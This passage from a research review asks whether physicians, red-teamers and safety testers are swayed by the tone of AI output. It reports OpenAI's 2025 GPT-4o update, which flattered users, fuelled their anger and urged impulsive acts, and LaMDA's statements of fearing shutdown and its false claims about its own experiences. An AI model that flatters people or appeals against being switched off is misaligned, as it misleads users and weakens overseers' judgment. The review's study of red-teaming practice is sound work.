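Interviews bear more directly on tone. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 physicians in Germany who were training as general practitioners, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Seven mentioned the danger of accepting plausible-sounding answers uncritically, and three of the 17 admitted that AI had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. One said that when answers are "already very elaborate", people tend to rely on them.

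Another trainee said that to notice that an answer is wrong, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge." Others said that physicians in general practice often lack that knowledge, because they see every kind of illness and have no senior colleague at hand. One thought a physician would be much more tempted to accept an answer if she didn't know it herself and couldn't discuss it with anyone. These accounts fit the experiments that tested experts outside their own fields, and suggest that a general practitioner can reach the limits of her expertise several times a day.

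These are the trainees' own impressions. Fourteen insisted that the decision remained theirs, and one said they took inspiration from AI without being persuaded by it. But people are bad at reporting such influences. The judges, for example, did not mention the sympathetic defendant in their written reasons. Elaborate answers also usually contain more information, so the trainees may have been responding to content as well as fluency.

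### Deferring to AI for legal protection

Physicians may follow an AI they don't believe, because disagreeing with it could count against them in court. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments in which mock jurors considered malpractice claims against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in the other. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 per cent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7 per cent in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

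A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another scan even if she is confident that the AI is wrong. In hospital records, her decision would look the same as if the AI had persuaded her. She would have the same reason however coldly the AI presented its finding, so discounting warm or confident wording would make no difference.

Fear of a lawsuit should make radiologists accept an AI's false alarms more readily than its false reassurance. If the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismisses it, the patient's lawyer can point to the flag in court. If the AI finds nothing and she orders a scan anyway, the likely result is an unnecessary test. In the earlier breast X-ray experiment, however, where radiologists faced no risk of a lawsuit, the most experienced ones were especially good at resisting suggestions that were too high.

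Mock jurors may decide differently from real juries, and courts have settled few cases of this kind. Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, so a good defence lawyer might reduce the risk. It is also unclear how many radiologists know about the finding or would act on it.

Researchers could separate fear of blame from persuasion by asking radiologists, after they see the AI's opinion, how likely they think a bleed is and what they would do next. If the AI's opinion changes only what they would do, the radiologists are protecting themselves or the patient without having changed their minds.

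Lawyers face nearly the opposite incentive, since a court may punish them for trusting an AI too much. If lawyers turned out to accept fewer AI errors than radiologists, these penalties might explain the difference, rather than legal expertise. But the threat of sanctions doesn't guarantee care. Charlotin's database includes more than 800 cases involving lawyers, many of them from long after the penalty in Mata's case made news.

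### Fatigue and workload

Dual-process theories suggest that tired people should rely more on surface cues, because weighing arguments takes effort. A physician who discounts a chatbot's kind tone in the morning might be more open to it by late afternoon. For this to happen, fatigue would have to weaken her judgment by increasing the influence of tone, but the best-known research tests only whether judgment changes.

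Linder and colleagues (2014), in *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics*, examined 21,867 visits for respiratory infections to 204 primary care clinicians. The odds that a patient received antibiotics were 26 per cent higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. From the overall prescribing rate of about 44 per cent, that increase would bring the rate to about 50 per cent. Writing a prescription is often easier than explaining why a patient doesn't need one, and Linder and colleagues saw the increase as a sign of decision fatigue, the idea that repeated decisions wear people down until they choose the easier option.

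But nobody assigned patients to time slots at random, and clinicians may have been running late as well as tired. A clinician with four people in the waiting room has a reason to be quick even if she is fully alert.

Later tests have weakened the case for a general effect. In a replication led by Hagger (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people on the related claim that exerting self-control on one task impairs it on the next. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. Calls reached the nurses in a nearly random order, which avoids much of the difficulty with the antibiotic study. They found no sign that the nurses' decisions changed in the way decision fatigue predicts.

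Evidence from radiology is mixed. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists look for fractures before and after a day's work, and their accuracy (AUC) fell from 0.885 to 0.852. A far larger trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether fatigue lowers the cancer detection rate in breast screening, where two people read each batch of X-rays. If both readers tire towards the end of a batch, reversing the order for one should catch more cancers, because they would no longer be tired for the same patients. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the detection rate was 0.88 per cent with the order reversed and 0.87 per cent without, a difference consistent with chance.

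A batch takes much less time than a working day, so the two results can both be right. Together they suggest that fatigue may slightly impair radiologists over a long day but has too little effect within a single batch to matter much.

Workload can reduce scrutiny even when nobody is tired. In a study of medical record alerts by Ancker and colleagues (2017), clinicians were about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. Although this is often called alert fatigue, a clinician with six reminders and ten minutes may not have time for all of them.

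Overload made these clinicians ignore the computer, while at the software company it coincided with more approvals without comment. One explanation is that busy people take whichever option requires the least effort. Dismissing an alert is easier than acting on it, and approving code is easier than finding fault with it. With AI drafts, the easiest option depends on the software. A busy physician may send a draft that opens ready to send, but may never look at one she has to click to see. If this explanation is right, it is a reason to worry more about the software's default option than about the draft's tone.

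Overload may matter in physicians' inboxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* links high message volume to constant interruptions and a heavier mental workload. In a study of more than 1,700 physicians, requests for medical advice were associated with significantly more after-hours work, especially among specialists. So specialists, whose knowledge may best equip them to judge drafts, may have to judge many of them late in the evening.

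None of these studies of fatigue and workload varied the tone of AI advice. A hospital could do so by randomly giving physicians warm or neutral versions of the same draft at different points in a shift, and calculating

change in cue effect = (warm − neutral, late in the shift) − (warm − neutral, early in the shift)

Suppose that early in the shift, physicians send 30 per cent of faulty neutral drafts and 35 per cent of faulty warm ones without fixing the error. Late in the shift, they send 45 and 50 per cent. Fatigue or workload has made them miss more errors, but the cue effect, the gap between warm and neutral drafts, is still 5 points, so warmth influences them no more than before. If the late figure for warm drafts were 60 per cent, the cue effect would have tripled to 15 points. To protect patients during this test, the hospital would have to mix simulated messages into the normal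 workload or have a second clinician check every reply before it goes out.

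## Evidence on red-teamers and safety testers

Red-teamers are paid to look for harmful or faulty behaviour in AI systems, whereas a physician with a full inbox usually hopes that the AI's draft is right. This habit of suspicion might make red-teamers harder to charm than other professionals. But their expertise is in how AI models fail, and they may know little about the subject of a particular answer.

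### What red-teamers know

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked 324 US crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. Some workers asked about weapons or illegal drugs, and the researchers weren't sure these workers knew enough to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. By contrast, a clinician reading a chatbot's advice on heartburn can judge the advice but may not know how chatbots typically go wrong.

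*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. A careful reader can often judge the first without special training, but judging the second may require knowledge of the subject. While labelling 1,040 replies by hand, the researchers noticed that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept a made-up claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Only one person did the labelling, so this is an observation rather than a measured error rate, but it fits the experiments in which experts judged material outside their field.

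Red-teamers know that models invent facts, but this knowledge protects them from a confident falsehood about an unfamiliar country only if it prompts them to look the claim up.

Red-teamers have very different backgrounds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and the rest on automated attacks. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Interview studies suggest that many specialists in the field have technical training. *Organization Matters* (2025) lists one domain expert, in risk and crisis management, among its 15 participants. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people trained in reinforcement learning (teaching AI by trial and error) saw red-teaming as a search for unexplored failures, while those trained in language processing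 saw it as sorting outputs into categories. Neither kind of training would enable them to judge whether a kindly worded answer about kidney disease is correct.

Subject experts can fill some of these gaps. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found critical clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. It also cites a study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. The group members may have noticed more harm or judged it more strictly, but neither would show that they discounted tone.

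### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best natural comparison between trained testers and ordinary users comes from an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it had made before the release.

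| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on malicious users; no release test tracked sycophancy |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

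The in-house experts were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour. OpenAI lists red-teaming as a separate check and doesn't say whether red-teamers tested this update or what they made of it, so the case is evidence about trained testers in general. It suggests that people who know a model's usual behaviour can notice a change in its manner that users enjoy or overlook. The testers were also working in their own field, where the theories and most of the experiments suggest that expertise should help most.

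However, the two groups had different tasks. The testers were looking for anything wrong with a new model, while the users had their own reasons for using it and only sometimes clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user can notice flattery and still like it. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have had to show both groups the same unlabeled pairs of old and new replies and ask which replies were sycophantic.

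OpenAI also doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that at least one tester complains about 80 per cent of the faulty ones. If testers also complain about 20 per cent of sound updates, a complaint raises the chance of a serious fault from 10 to 31 per cent. If they complain about 60 per cent of sound updates, it raises the chance to only 13 per cent. These figures are invented, but without the real ones it's impossible to know whether the testers were good at spotting faults or just complained about most updates.

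The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, which suggests that they noticed the change but did not recognize the danger. Evaluators who notice a warm tone may still be influenced by it.

OpenAI wrote its account after the update had failed, when vague doubts would have been easier to remember. But the company had little to gain by admitting it had overruled its own experts, which makes the basic story more believable.

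The users' approval was also a poor check because it was the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI had trained the update using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable, and then relied partly on similar ratings to judge the result. If users tend to reward flattery, the trial would have repeated the mistake made in training. OpenAI has since said it will treat personality problems as a possible reason to block a release, and give hands-on testing more weight.

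### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

A tester can also be completely won over. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization, began talking to LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, in 2021 to check whether it produced discriminatory language or hate speech. By June 2022, when the Washington Post reported his story, he was convinced that LaMDA was sentient. Google reviewed his evidence, rejected his conclusion and later dismissed him.

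Lemoine published a transcript in which LaMDA described loneliness and a deep fear of being switched off. These are strong sincerity cues, but a model trained on human writing can produce them whether or not it feels anything, so on their own they are poor evidence of feelings. When Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA sometimes described experiences it could not have had, such as being in a classroom, it replied that it was trying to empathize. He knew these statements were false but still believed its claims about its inner life, which he had no way to check.

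Lemoine's case shows that people with technical jobs, even those testing a system, can come to believe it is sentient. It is weaker evidence on whether technical knowledge protects people who rely on it, because Lemoine said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist. Some of his questions also assumed that LaMDA was sentient, which encouraged answers consistent with that assumption.

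Lemoine's case also doesn't show how common such beliefs are. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else making similar claims. But this doesn't give a reliable rate, since a colleague who was half persuaded had good reason to keep quiet after seeing what happened to Lemoine. There was also no group of lay people who had spent as long with LaMDA. Professionals do no better than anyone else at detecting lies, which gives little reason to expect a large difference between experts and lay people here.

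### Agreement on whether an attack succeeded

If red-teamers shared a clear standard, they should at least agree on when a model has failed. Ganguli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 of the conversations from their exercise. Three reviewers scored each one from 0 to 4 on how successfully the red-teamer had made the assistant say something bad.

| Raters and scale | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Red-teamer and three reviewers, five-point scale | 0.32 |
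| Red-teamer and three reviewers, success or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only, success or failure | 0.55 |

Red-teamers rated about 35 per cent of their own attempts successful. If the reviewers did so at about the same rate, two raters would agree on 54.5 per cent of conversations by chance, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they actually agreed on about 80 per cent. Agreement was slightly lower when one of the raters had carried out the attack. Attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve, and may have judged the result by that.

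The reviewers were freelancers recruited online, so these figures measure agreement among crowdworkers in 2022, when models were much weaker than today's. Trained annotators also disagreed often in more recent work. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), 17 annotators, and later 12, rated how harmful eight models' replies were on a five-point scale. They gave exactly the same rating between 46 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest for the two Pixtral models, which also produced harmful replies most often.

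These percentages aren't comparable with the kappas because they include agreement by chance. Most disagreements were by a single step, especially between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". If a friendly tone affects these judgments, it could most easily change the outcome at that boundary, where a small change in judgment moves a reply between safe and unsafe.

Some disagreement probably reflects unclear instructions. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm. Only 13 used human annotators to judge the results, while 35 used an LLM, so many safety tests have no human judge who could be swayed by a reply's tone.

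### Whether anyone has tested tone directly

None of these studies gave red-teamers and lay raters warm and neutral versions of the same output, and none compared expert and crowd red-teamers on the same replies. Feffer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on wording, but they varied the attack instructions, used AI agents as the attackers and held expertise fixed.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings that developers use to train models. It found that people judged equivalent prompts as more or less harmful depending on their wording. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This suggests that judgments of harm are unstable enough for tone to influence them. But the study did not test warmth, and its raters were not red-teamers or safety testers and judged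 the harm of users' prompts, not AI replies.

The other study, *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), had 80 people moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site. A control group saw the original comments. The other groups saw versions that hid the target of the abuse, and for two of those groups software had also replaced offensive expressions with milder ones. People who saw altered comments rated the hatred as less severe, but every group made the right decision 75 to 80 per cent of the time. The groups with milder wording caught slightly more of the hateful comments.

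Softer language may therefore make something seem less bad without changing what people do about it. The 1985 persuasion experiment also gave weak evidence of this pattern. However, a politely worded insult may really be less severe, and moderators who know that software has toned down a comment can allow for it. The participants were also role-playing as moderators, so the result doesn't show how experienced moderators would react.

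### Strain and judgment

Red-teamers often have to read disturbing material, and may have to produce it too. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that producing it adds a strain that content moderators don't face, because red-teamers have to think and write like malicious users. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no new data. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted little empirical research on the psychological effects.

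*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the studies to include professional red-teamers, surveyed 67 people who review or produce content for a living, only nine of them red-teamers. It also interviewed 22 people, including seven red-teamers. Some interviewees described guilt, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness, but survey respondents on average rated their sleep between "fair" and "good" and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, while most respondents spent 30 to 40.

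Other exercises have had mixed effects on participants. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, who could choose their own topics, generally enjoyed the work. Kim and colleagues studied 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending less prestigious universities. In a session of two hours or more, the participants tried to get an AI to express the same prejudice. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a greater sense of agency. The researchers had excluded seven volunteers with possible symptoms of trauma, so the session might have been harder on a less carefully screened group.

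Strain appears more severe among content moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied an international sample of 166 moderators and a US sample of 45, which included a comparison group of data labellers and technical support workers. About 26 per cent of the moderators in each sample probably had post-traumatic stress disorder. This rate may not apply to red-teamers, many of whom spend less time on harmful material.

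These studies measured wellbeing, not whether strained workers make more mistakes, and research on fatigue in other professions is too mixed to answer that question. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud judgment. A hardened tester might let more harmful replies through, while a hypervigilant one might flag more harmless ones. Either change would affect how strict the tester is but could leave the effect of a warm tone unchanged. The hate-speech experiment measured both accuracy and fatigue, but it varied how the comments appeared, not how tired people were, and found no difference in fatigue between the groups.
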